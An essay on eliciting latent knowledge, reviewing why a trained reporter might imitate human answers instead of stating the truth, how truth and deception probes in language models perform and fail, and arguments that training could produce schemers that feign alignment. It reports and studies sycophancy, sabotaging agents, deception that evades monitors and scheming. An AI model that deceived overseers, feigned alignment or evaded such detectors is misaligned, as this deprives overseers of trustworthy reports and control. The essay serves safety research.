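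As the predictor grows, the translator's definitions may keep getting longer, while the human simulator's complexity stays the same because it depends only on the person's model. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents solid objects, the definition of a person can be fairly short. If it represents molecules, the definition must also specify which arrangements of molecules form objects, and if it represents atoms or fields, the definition needs further steps.

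In an invented example, a human model takes 1,000,000 bits. A translator takes 100,000 bits if the predictor represents solid objects, plus 300,000 for each further layer between the predictor's variables and human concepts. The honest reporter and the human simulator are equally long with three further layers, and the human simulator is shorter with four.

Christiano and colleagues accept that the physics example is unrealistic and could not continue forever. They worry more about messy mismatches, in which a network computes with quantities that match no human concept.

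The argument uses conditional complexity, which doesn't count the length of the predictor itself. For use in practice, the report suggests penalties such as weight decay or early stopping (ending training before the network has fully fitted the data), and it predicts that essentially all such penalties will fail in the same way. That prediction needs more support than the report gives, because neither weight size nor speed of learning ranks functions in the same order as program length. A translator that combines thousands of the predictor's variables could require a long program and still be easy to learn if a weighted sum of those variables is enough.

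### When the predictor already contains a human model

A predictor that has to predict what people will do needs a model of people. The reporter can then use this model without encoding it again and only has to specify where it is. Suppose this takes 1,000 bits, everything else takes as many bits as before, and there are no further layers.

| Does the predictor contain a human model? | Human simulator's extra bits | Direct translator's extra bits | Shorter reporter |
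|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | Direct translator, by 900,000 bits |
| Yes | 1,000 | 100,000 | Human simulator, by 99,000 bits |

Honesty is the simpler rule in the first row but not in the second, although both rows compare the same two rules. If training followed the universal prior, in which each extra bit halves a rule's probability, the human simulator in the second row would be 2⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the translator. But nobody has shown that training follows this prior.

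Mistakes in the training answers also favour the human simulator, because it can reproduce them. Suppose people answer 1 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrongly, in ways that a model of them would predict. The direct translator can't predict these mistakes, so each answer takes about 0.08 bits more to encode than with a perfect human simulator. Even in the first row, the translator's advantage of 900,000 bits would be gone after about 11 million examples. A learner that minimised description length would then switch to the human simulator, so collecting more data could make the reporter less honest.

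The direct translator might also use the human model. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up that grew out of joint work with Christiano, considers this very plausible, since a model of people has to contain a lot of information about how they use words. The translator could use this information to find out what "diamond" refers to. But to match the human simulator's 1,000 bits, it would have to get 99,000 of its 100,000 bits from the human model.

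The follow-up also describes two cases in which this would not work. If the human model represents individual neurons, there may be no easy way to read the meanings of words from it. If it represents how people reason in words, it will include their biases, and a translator that copies this reasoning will also copy its mistakes, which makes the translator a human simulator.

### Making the honest model pay for itself

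Christiano also proposed changing the training process so that the honest model's extra complexity would "pay for itself". In his example, the world model takes a trillion bits. A *head* is a part of the network that produces answers from the world model. The honest head takes 10,000 bits and the head that predicts human answers takes 1,000, so a simplicity bias would favor the second head by 9,000 bits.

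His alternative specifies the model in two stages:

1. Specify both heads and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. This costs 500 billion bits plus 11,000.
2. Fill in the other half, on the condition that the two heads agree on a set of trusted questions.

Without the condition, the second stage would take another 500 billion bits. But most ways of filling in the human model would produce people who use words wrongly, and then the heads would disagree. If only one human model in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ meets the condition, the condition saves 10,000 bits. The total is then a trillion bits plus 1,000, the same as for a model with only the human-predicting head. In effect, the model specifies the meanings of words once and uses them to work out how people talk.

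This only removes the human simulator's advantage. To give the honest head an advantage, Christiano would add examples in which a simple labelling process makes a mistake that a more careful one catches. A head that predicts the simple process would no longer fit the data. One that predicts the careful process still would, but he hoped it would be more complex, at 2,000 bits in the illustration.

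*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* describes several ways a dishonest model could exploit the condition. For example, a model could check that it correctly predicts one half of every training input from the other half, instead of checking that two heads agree. This check alone might determine most of the world model, including how people use language. Also requiring the heads to agree would then reduce the model's complexity by almost nothing, which would not offset the complexity added by the honest head.

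A possible remedy is to apply the condition to all possible inputs, so that it reveals nothing about the training data. But then the condition needs an exception for inputs that people could not understand. If the human model understood nothing, every input would be an exception, and the condition would save no bits. The follow-up describes each of these problems as essentially fatal to the version of the proposal it affects, though it suggests some ways forward.

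The proposal measures simplicity by the description length of the whole model, given that the heads agree. Ordinary training does not impose this condition, so designers would need a new training procedure that does. Christiano thought it unlikely that many of the details would hold up.

### Whether the predictor limits the translator

Christiano later argued that there might be a limit to how complex the direct translator can get relative to the predictor. On his informal definition, a predictor "knows" a fact only if it behaves differently depending on that fact in a way that lowers its loss. A translator for such facts should not have to be more complex than the part of the predictor that uses them, plus an amount that depends on the person's model. For example, its complexity might always be 0.1 per cent of the predictor's. Learning both would then be barely harder than learning the predictor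 alone.

This would make an honest reporter feasible, but not necessarily the simplest one that fits. For a predictor of a trillion bits, 0.1 per cent is a billion bits. That is 1,000 times as many bits as it took to build the human model from scratch in the earlier example, so a simplicity bias would still favour the human simulator.

The bound may also fail. A predictor might represent the diamond's position and the vault's walls without computing whether the diamond is inside. The reporter would then have to do that calculation itself. People can ask any number of such questions, and some require very long calculations.

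Restricting "knowledge" to what lowers the predictor's loss would exclude many of these questions, but it might also exclude important ones. Once a fake image covers the camera, events behind it may no longer affect the video, in which case the predictor would not count as knowing whether the diamond is still there. A more modest goal is an honest reporter for a fixed list of questions, whose total complexity would be limited. For the vault, a short list might be enough.

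### Penalising computation time

Program length does not measure how long a reporter takes to answer. The human simulator has to work through a person's reasoning for every question, while the direct translator can often look up something the predictor has already computed. A penalty on computation time might therefore favour honesty even if a penalty on length does not.

If simulating a person takes a fixed amount of time, this penalty has the same weakness as the penalty on complexity. A predictor might have 10 trillion variables, and the translator might have to read a large share of them to answer almost any question.

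But simulating a person who draws the best possible conclusions could take far more time on harder problems. The translator can avoid much of this work by reusing inference the predictor has already done. Reuse can shorten the program by at most the length of the human model, but the time it saves can keep growing as computers become more powerful.

Whether this penalty helps depends on the training questions. If they require little inference, simulating a person takes little computation. Both reporters may fail on extremely hard questions, such as what an encrypted message says, so those questions may not distinguish between them. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about this penalty than about the penalty on complexity, because a well-chosen dataset might give the translator a large enough advantage.

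Abram Demski, another researcher on this problem, proposed a measure that combines length and time. An agent has *L-knowledge* of an answer if some program always finds the right answer and its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time is less than *L*. A 6-bit program that runs for 8 steps scores 6 + 3 = 9. The computer scientist Leonid Levin had defined a similar measure for strings. Demski also argued that no practical training process can reliably find the translator if it can be arbitrarily complex by this measure.

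The choice of measure can decide which reporter counts as simpler. Suppose the predictor contains a human model, and the lengths are again 1,000 and 100,000 bits. If the human simulator takes 2⁴⁰ steps (about a trillion) and the direct translator takes 2²⁰ (about a million), the scores are as follows:

| Measure | Direct translator | Human simulator | Simpler reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in bits | 100,000 | 1,000 | Human simulator |
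| Steps | About 1 million | About 1 trillion | Direct translator |
| Length plus log of steps | 100,020 | 1,040 | Human simulator |

Doubling the running time adds only one bit on Demski's measure, so the human simulator would have to run for 2⁹⁹⁰²⁰ steps for the two reporters to tie.

Extra steps are much harder for a feed-forward network, because they require extra layers. A reporter with only a few layers may be unable to simulate a person's reasoning but could still look up an answer. This limit favours the direct translator, unless the predictor has already computed what people will believe, in which case the human simulator can look up its answer too.

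### Penalising late information

The human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor produces last. The direct translator can use variables that the predictor computed earlier. Designers could therefore penalise a reporter for the amount of computation the predictor needed to produce the values the reporter reads. They would also have to penalise the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the predictor's computation itself.

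Suppose a thief takes the diamond behind a fake screen that later rips in view of the camera. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The human simulator cannot answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip, because that determines what people will believe.

A more careful thief can reverse this order. Suppose the thief makes the camera show the diamond whatever happens, then steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the thief may still take it. A dishonest reporter could look for proof either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is, and answer "safe" as soon as it found one. If this ever saved computation on the training questions, the penalty would favour the dishonest reporter.

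Christiano and colleagues consider two further penalties. The first targets reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator depends on the exact meaning of one predictor's variables, whereas a human simulator works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. But a human simulator could evade the penalty by checking which predictor it is connected to and giving nonsense answers if that predictor is the wrong one. The check requires a description of the predictor, which can be short even for a huge predictor, such as a physics simulation that tracks vast numbers of atoms obeying a few laws.

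The other penalty targets inconsistent answers. A human simulator might report tampering in one break-in but not in a nearly identical one where the tampering is invisible. People could notice the pattern and penalise it. However, a reporter could learn to give answers that look consistent to people, and the effort this takes may depend on the human model rather than the size of the predictor. The report calls this objection far from watertight.

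All these penalties would be added to ordinary training. Even if one of them made the direct translator the simplest reporter by the measure it penalises, gradient descent would still have to find it.

### The prize proposals

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new methods. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Prizes went to proposals that overcame the counterexamples it had already listed. It then described new counterexamples to the main types of proposal.

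Some entrants tried to detect human simulators by what they contain. A human simulator includes a model of people, so its internal state should help other networks predict human behaviour. But a program can be *obfuscated*, or rewritten so that it gives the same answers while its parts become practically impossible to reuse. Obfuscation makes the program longer and slower, but a human simulator that started out much simpler and faster than the translator can remain so afterwards. In the example where the predictor contains a human model, the simulator can grow by 99,000 bits before it is as long as the translator. Ordinary training doesn't obviously favour obfuscation, but a penalty on recognisable human models would.

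Another proposal used smoothness as its measure. Suppose a thief raises a fake screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter of a second, and so on, until the tenth screen goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives the same answer about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator switches from "gone" to "there", so penalizing abrupt changes should favor the translator. But this assumes that the predictor represents similar situations in similar ways. If it stores its information as sentences, inserting "not" is a small change to its state but may describe a completely different situation, and the translator's answers would then change abruptly too.

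Other entrants suggested training a series of increasingly powerful predictors and adapting the reporter to each one. The first predictor is simple, so the direct translator may be the simplest reporter for it. If each new predictor differs only slightly from the last, a small update might keep the reporter honest, while switching to simulating a person would take a larger update. This strategy relies on the path training takes, much as networks learn a staircase function one step at a time.

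The path may contain a gap, though. If a predictor starts using a new prediction method alongside the old one, the translator needs a whole new set of definitions, even while the new method has little influence. Adding a human simulator for the new method may be easier, and the resulting reporter could be honest only about what the old method represents.

Several proposals used a series of increasingly careful judges, in the hope that a network trained on their answers would extrapolate to the truth. The network might instead learn to imitate a judge slightly more careful than any of them, whom a clever thief could still fool. Telling the network how careful each judge was doesn't solve the problem, because nothing in the data determines what it should do for a level of care that no real judge could reach. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a related idea to language models.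 It trains a model under oversight of varying quality, then tries to elicit the answers that an ideal evaluator would want. The 2022 objection to the earlier proposals seems to apply here too, although it doesn't show that the extrapolation will fail in practice.

Many of these counterexamples assume that human simulation is much simpler and faster than direct translation. They are good evidence that penalties would not easily overcome such an advantage, but no evidence that human simulators have this advantage in real networks.

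### Which simplicity matters in training

The hopeful argument depends on two claims, that the honest rule is simpler and that training favours simpler rules. The first is easiest to defend when simplicity means program length and the predictor contains no human model. Experiments support the second for other measures of simplicity, such as smoothness and ease of extraction. The argument works only if both claims are true of the same measure.

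Designers could try to make the two rules give different answers in training, so that less depends on simplicity. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a system with one kind of syntax for factual statements and another for what people say. "The diamond is in the room" and "A guard said that the diamond is in the room" would be separate claims with separate probabilities. The paper presents this as a partial remedy that covers only beliefs the system can express in words. Designers would still have to ensure that the factual statements match the truth when everyone is mistaken.

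When the two rules fit equally well, the most relevant evidence is probably that networks tend to rely on features that are easy to extract before training. Suppose a weighted sum of the predictor's activations indicates whether the diamond is in the room. The reporter can then learn to answer this question honestly without learning a complete translation of the predictor's variables. But another weighted sum might indicate what people will believe, and that signal could be stronger. Which signal is stronger may also vary by question, so the same reporter could be honest about where the diamond is but repeat human opinion about whether a guard is loyal.

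## Whether truth is easy to read out of language models

Honest answering is easy to learn only if the network represents the truth in a form that is easy to extract. Researchers can test this on language models, because people already know whether many statements are true. They train a linear probe to distinguish the activations that true statements produce from those that false statements produce. The probe's weights define a *truth direction* in activation space, along which the two groups lie apart. If one direction worked for every topic, an honest reporter would only need to compute one weighted sum of the activations.

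Most studies score a probe by its *AUROC*, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive example, such as a lie, above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score near 0 means the probe ranks examples almost exactly backwards, so it still captures plenty of relevant information.

### Transfer and false alarms in recent models

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B using five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and descriptions of ethical or unethical behaviour. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. The five kinds have little in common apart from being true or at least plausible, so this is good evidence that a broad truth direction exists.

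The same probes almost completely failed on *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with a user to please them, scoring about 0.55. The researchers first asked the model a science question without any context. They then asked it again, adding a biography of a user who had, for example, a PhD in mathematics and preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. The model's choice between its own answer and the user's is much like the choice between answering honestly and predicting what a person would say.

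Some of the switches may not have been lies. A model might come to favour an answer because an expert endorsed it, and a working truth probe should not flag that answer as false. *Not One Belief* (2026) found something similar in the small model Qwen2.5-7B, where the output of a probe fitted to the model's first answers followed whichever answer the model kept after the user spoke again. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they need to evaluate deception detectors, because they can rarely be confident that a given output is deceptive or honest.

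When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their data, including the sycophantic answers, it worked on all of it. So a more general direction exists, but training on ordinary statements does not find it. The model may not use this direction, though. In a smaller Llama model, adding a general direction to the activations slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers, while adding most of the directions specific to one kind of data slightly strengthened it.

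Training a pretrained language model to be a helpful assistant seems to separate sycophancy from other falsehoods. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the pretrained 70B model, but 0.62 in the finished assistant.

The most encouraging recent results come from large models and large amounts of data. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on AI agents that were secretly sabotaging their task. With a threshold that allowed 1 per cent false positives, the best probe for each model flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than did a monitor built on another language model, Kimi K3. On the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, the gap was 25 to 28 percentage points. But the probes were still improving at 153,000 training examples, the most tested. If we measure complexity by how many examples a learner needs, as prequential coding does,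 a good sabotage detector is not especially simple, even though it is linear.

A probe can also have a high AUROC but a poor detection rate when few false positives are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified results with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8 per cent of the deceptive cases at a 2 per cent false positive rate, but only 18.9 per cent at 1 per cent. If a monitor with these rates checked 10,000 cases, 100 of them deceptive, it would catch about 57 and raise 198 false alarms at the looser threshold, or catch about 19 and raise 99 at the stricter one. *Social Priors* (2026) found a similar pattern for a truth direction in Qwen3-32B. Across 15 fine-tuned versions of the model, the median AUROC was 0.96, but the median detection rate was 50 per cent at 1 per cent false positives.

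### What else a probe might be tracking

Researchers usually get examples of deception by instructing a model to deceive, so a probe trained on them may learn to recognise the instruction. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 models had answered correctly in 29 to 41 per cent of the "deceptive" examples, despite their instructions. The probe distinguished both these correct answers and the successful lies from honest examples, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. It was therefore detecting that the model had been told to lie, or perhaps an intention to lie, rather than falsehood.

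Probes trained this way transfer badly. In the largest Gemma 3 model, a probe trained on instructed false answers scored 0.147 on cases where the model contradicted its own estimated belief. The standard probes also failed when the style changed, such as when the model answered like a pirate, although training on four styles restored an average AUROC of about 0.98 on four others. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector with an overall AUROC of 0.98 that barely distinguished truthful answers from deception nobody had asked for. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and reports that the design of the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in performance.

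Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the features that earlier probes tracked. They had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers in and out of character. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said as an ordinary assistant. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed to flag the characters' false claims, particularly when the true answers also appeared under the character's instructions.

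They then built three sets of examples in which truth conflicted with a feature that normally accompanies it:

- **Compliance:** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appears in round brackets, and a wrong answer, 11, in square ones.
- **Likelihood:** Earlier questions in the prompt have wrong answers because a scoring rule rewards them, so another wrong answer is the likelier continuation.
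- **A character's belief:** The prompt says that the character privately believes a falsehood, but does not tell the model to state it.

Every earlier probe failed at least one of these tests, but a new linear probe passed all three. Its training data combined elementary facts with answers that conflicted with the instructions. So these models did have a simple readout of truth, but the usual training data had led probes to other simple readouts.

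### Truth directions and the word "not"

Early work on truth directions ran into the same problem with much simpler statements. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that one direction separated true from false statements across several topics. But probes trained only on affirmative statements often failed on negated ones. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues explained this with two directions, one along which true statements always lie on the same side and another along which negation reverses the sides. For statements about where cities are, the second direction in effect indicates whether the city is in the country named, regardless of whether the sentence contains "not".

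In affirmative statements the two features always agree, so a probe can use either or both. The table shows a hypothetical probe that adds them. In one layer, the truth feature has strength 1 and the matching feature has strength 2. In a later layer, the strengths are reversed.

| Statement | True? | Do city and country match? | Score when matching is stronger | Score when truth is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
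| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No | −3 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes | 1 | −1 |

The probe is right about both affirmative statements in either layer. In the earlier layer, it is wrong about both negated ones.

Real models show this change from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities scored close to 0 on the negated versions. At layer 7, the direction that negation reverses explained about 38 per cent of the variance related to truth, and the general direction about 10 per cent. The two were equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, and by the middle of the network the general direction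 was dominant. Fel and colleagues counted an image feature as simpler if a linear probe could decode it in earlier layers. By that standard, "these belong together" is probably simpler for this model than "this is true".

Comparisons between numbers give a similar result. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reviews Marks and Tegmark's figures for two Llama-2 models. Probes trained on sentences of the form "*x* is larger than *y*" were right about 7 per cent of "smaller than" sentences in the 13B model and 55 per cent in the 70B model. Replacing "larger" with "smaller" turns every true sentence into a false one, so a probe that ignores this word should get almost everything wrong. Probes trained on both kinds of comparison were 97 per cent accurate on sentences about Spanish translations of English words. A classifier that saw only the wording was 49 per cent accurate on those sentences, so the probes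 must have found more than surface patterns.

Truth is harder to read out when the model has to work it out in several steps. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on two-city lists scored 0.57 on these statements, while one trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. Probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two, and worse again with three. Poulis and colleagues used models with at most 9 billion parameters and did not check whether these models could answer the harder questions, so larger models may do better.

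### Searching for truth without labels

Labels from people limit a probe to questions that people can answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true:

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
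2. Record the model's activations for both versions. Subtract the average over all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the answer word itself does not stand out.
3. Train a linear probe that turns the activations into probabilities *p* (for the "Yes" version being true) and *q* (for the "No" version), using the loss below.

loss = (*p* − (1 − *q*))² + (the smaller of *p* and *q*)²

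The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45. The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "yes", so Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

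Across ten datasets and five models, the method's accuracy averaged 71.2 per cent. The models' own answers averaged 67.2 per cent after a correction for favouring one answer, and a probe trained with labels averaged 83.7 per cent. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This did not affect most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The method's accuracy on UnifiedQA did not fall, which suggested that it had found something separate from the model's output.

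Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss without tracking truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as having an even number of letters, a probe can give 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and are as confident as possible, so the loss is zero. What the method finds must therefore depend on the probe's inductive bias and on which features are prominent in the activations.

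In one experiment, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and applied the method to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead detected perfectly which word had been added. In a more realistic version, the prompt said whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and the probes detected Alice's opinion. In both cases, simpler methods that look for the main ways activations vary gave similar results, so the consistency loss seemed to contribute little.

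Burns and colleagues had hoped that few features besides truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar and colleagues reply that it is useful for a model of internet text to represent the beliefs of many groups and individuals, and that these beliefs are consistent too. In the terms used for reporters, the method cannot distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, so it finds whichever readout is more prominent.

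### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, designed an experiment in which a speaker's answers differ from the truth in a known way. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he would call "37 + 15 = 62" true and "37 + 15 = 52" false. They created 96 such "quirky" models from 8 base models and 12 tasks.

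The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice, where the correct answer is also the model's output, so a probe could learn to track either one. They then tested the probes on prompts with Bob, where the two differ. They scored each probe on a scale from 0 per cent, the performance of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, to 100 per cent, the performance of a probe trained on the truth and tested with Alice. The best probe reached 89 per cent. When trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it reached 75 per cent, with an AUROC of 0.79, where 0 per cent corresponded to 0.53 and 100 per cent to 0.87.

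Contrast-consistent search averaged 54 per cent on the hard questions when fitted to Alice's easy ones, but 15 per cent when fitted to all the examples, as its inventors intended. It rarely followed Bob, but it was not very accurate to begin with.

Probes on middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe came close to its best performance on the trusted examples. This worked fairly well in their experiments, and it resembles the proposal to penalise reporters that rely on information the predictor computes late.

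Of the older experiments, this one comes closest to separating "true" from "what this speaker would say". Bob makes mistakes in a consistent pattern, and the model has to be able to produce both his answer and the right one. The experiment changes only a name, whereas instructing a model to lie changes the whole task. The results suggest that a model can still represent the truth while its output follows someone's errors, and that a simple probe can often find that representation.

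But Alice never makes a mistake, so a probe that tracked "what Alice would say" would have scored exactly as well as one that tracked the truth. In the vault example, the people who label the training data are in Alice's position, but they can make mistakes, and the danger is that the reporter repeats them. A closer test would include questions that Alice gets wrong and train the probes only on questions she gets right. Bob's mistakes also follow artificial rules, which the models learned after pretraining had already taught them a great deal about the world.

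### From an available readout to a selected one

Even if a truth direction exists, training on human answers may select a different readout that fits those answers equally well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a small game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model must report it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. When the model reports to an ally, the true bit and the required answer are the same, so a probe trained only on these cases could learn either.

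In a version of Gemma 2 that had learned through rewards to deceive every rival, the ally-trained probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals because it tracked the required answer almost perfectly. A probe trained on both allies and rivals, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. It could not have done this by combining the required answer with the speaker's role, because the true bit is the exclusive-or of those two. The activations must have also contained the bit in a simpler form, which the ally-trained probe did not use.

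Small differences in the instructions can change the outcome. Jayabahu also compared two ally-trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one fitted under the instructions used in the test and the other under slightly different ones. Both were perfect on new ally prompts, but on the same rival prompts one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. A designer could not have told from the ally results which probe to trust. However, the game is very simple, and since the prompt states the bit, the probe may only be reading a stored copy of it.

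One possible explanation is that the signals differ in strength. Suppose "what people will say" is three times as strong as "what is true", like colour and shape in the earlier linear unit. A reporter trained on cases where the two agree will then get 0.9 of its output from the first signal and 0.1 from the second. When the truth is "yes" but people would say "no", its output will be 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so it will answer "no" even though the truth is linearly decodable.

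In most of these studies, researchers solved the problem by adding examples in which truth and its rival disagreed, such as negated statements, badly formatted correct answers or labelled lies. Researchers can do this only when they know the truth and have thought of the rival. Neither condition holds for questions that people cannot check. The "hard" questions in these experiments do not test that case, because the researchers knew the answers.

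*Telling FIBS* includes a test that relies less on human knowledge. The researchers asked models exam questions, took the answers as the models' beliefs, and then pressured the models to change them. In most of the larger models, probes detected the changed answers almost perfectly, but so did simply asking the model. The labels come from the model's unpressured answers. If a model has already learned to give the answer a person would give, those answers will contain people's mistakes, and a probe trained on them will count those mistakes as the model's beliefs.

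## Whether intended aims are the simpler aims

A network that acts, for example by playing a game or running a company's accounts, can cause harm even if it answers every question honestly. Its actions may serve an *aim*, an outcome they tend to bring about in many situations, and this may not be the aim its designers intended. Several aims can lead to the same behaviour in training, just as honesty and imitation can lead to the same answers. The aim a network learns then depends on its inductive bias, and researchers disagree about whether simplicity favours the intended aim.

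### The case for unintended aims

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues that training is likely to produce models that behave well only as a means to some other end. Suppose a model's aim is to collect as many gold coins as possible over the coming decades. If it knows it is in training and that misbehaviour would lead the designers to change it, its best plan is to do what they want until it has more freedom. Researchers call such a model a *schemer*. In training, it behaves just like a model with the intended aim.

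Hubinger measures a model's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm that its weights carry out. His argument has four premises:

1. Training includes enough difficult cases that any successful model must understand what its designers want.
2. Successful models need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so their code differs mainly in the part that specifies the aim.
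3. The intended aim is complicated, while a schemer can have any long-term aim, including a very simple one.
4. Training favours models with shorter code.

The table compares a schemer with the two kinds of aligned model that Hubinger considers.

| Model | What the code must specify about the aim | Extra reasoning while running |
|---|---|---|
| Has the intended aim built in | The whole intended aim | None |
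| Aims at whatever the designers want | A reliable way to identify what they want | A little, to work out what that is |
| Schemer | Any long-term aim, such as gold coins | Working out that good behaviour now will serve the aim later |

As the intended aim becomes more complicated, the code for both aligned models gets longer, but the schemer's does not. The schemer's extra reasoning makes it slower, so a bias towards fast algorithms would count against it. Hubinger doubts that designers can rely on this bias. In one set of translation experiments, the smallest networks that could fit the training data generalised worst, which he takes as evidence that real data favour short algorithms over fast ones. But network size is only a rough stand-in for running time.

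He also gives a version of the argument based on what gradient descent can easily reach. Early in training, a model might pursue a rough substitute for the intended aim, even though it has a better understanding of what the designers want. Correcting the substitute could take many small steps, each with less benefit than the last. Extending the substitute into the distant future might take only one step, after which the model would use everything it knows about the designers' wishes to look good.

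Hubinger does not know how large the schemer's advantage is. He thinks a modest change to training might overcome an advantage of 10 bits, but that one of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different kind of training.

### What it costs to adopt an aim

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines how large this advantage could be and what "simple" means in the argument. Carlsmith calls Hubinger's measure *re-writing simplicity*, because it measures how simple the network's algorithm would be if rewritten in a language such as Python. The result depends on the language chosen, and Carlsmith is unsure when that matters. He prefers *parameter simplicity*, roughly the number of weights the network uses to encode the algorithm.

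He distinguishes both from a use of "simple" that just means "likely in advance". In that sense, "the murderer is a man" is simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". Simpler models are then more likely by definition, so we learn nothing from this about what training does.

Carlsmith's main reason to think that gradient descent selects for parameter simplicity is that an algorithm using fewer weights leaves more for other tasks, which should improve performance. This applies to re-writing simplicity only if short programs also need few weights, which is not true of programs with loops in a feed-forward network. Carlsmith also mentions evidence that random weights favour simple functions, but he had not examined it in depth.

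Even if training favours simple aims, the possible saving may be small. Suppose a network has a trillion weights and uses 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million weights, or a millionth of the network. A schemer would save much less than this by not aiming at honesty, because it still needs the concept to understand its designers. It would save only the extra weights needed to use the concept as an aim.

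Hubinger describes this as adding a *pointer*, a reference to a concept stored elsewhere in the network. If the network has a million concepts, giving each one a number takes about 20 bits per concept, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. The number for a complicated concept need not be longer than the number for a simple one. Even with 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, 50 bits are enough. Carlsmith calculates that, at one weight per bit, 50 bits would take up one twenty-billionth of a trillion-weight network.

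The network could also give shorter numbers to some concepts. If pleasure is concept number 15 and an obscure idea from Japanese aesthetics is number 125,355, the first number takes about 4 bits and the second about 17. A schemer could then have whichever suitable aim has the shortest number. Carlsmith finds this version of the simplicity argument the most plausible, although he warns against taking the numbered list too seriously.

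Whether 20 bits is a small advantage depends on how strongly training favours simplicity. Twenty weights in a trillion would hardly affect a penalty on the size of the weights. But if training followed the universal prior, 20 bits would make the simpler model about a million times as likely as the other.

Data can easily outweigh a 20-bit advantage if the two aims lead to different actions. Suppose the intended aim makes the correct action almost certain, while the other aim gives it a probability of one half. Each such example then favors the intended aim by one bit, so 20 examples cancel the other aim's advantage. These examples don't count against a schemer, because it takes the correct action in training anyway.

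Carlsmith has several further reservations:

- **Planning:** A schemer must reason about when to behave well and when to stop. This may take extra weights, which could cost more than its simpler aim saves.
- **The intended aim:** It may itself be simple, such as collecting gold coins in the current game.
- **Strange predictions:** If training selected strongly for simple aims, it might produce a schemer that wants to maximise the amount of hydrogen, even if hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith doubts this.
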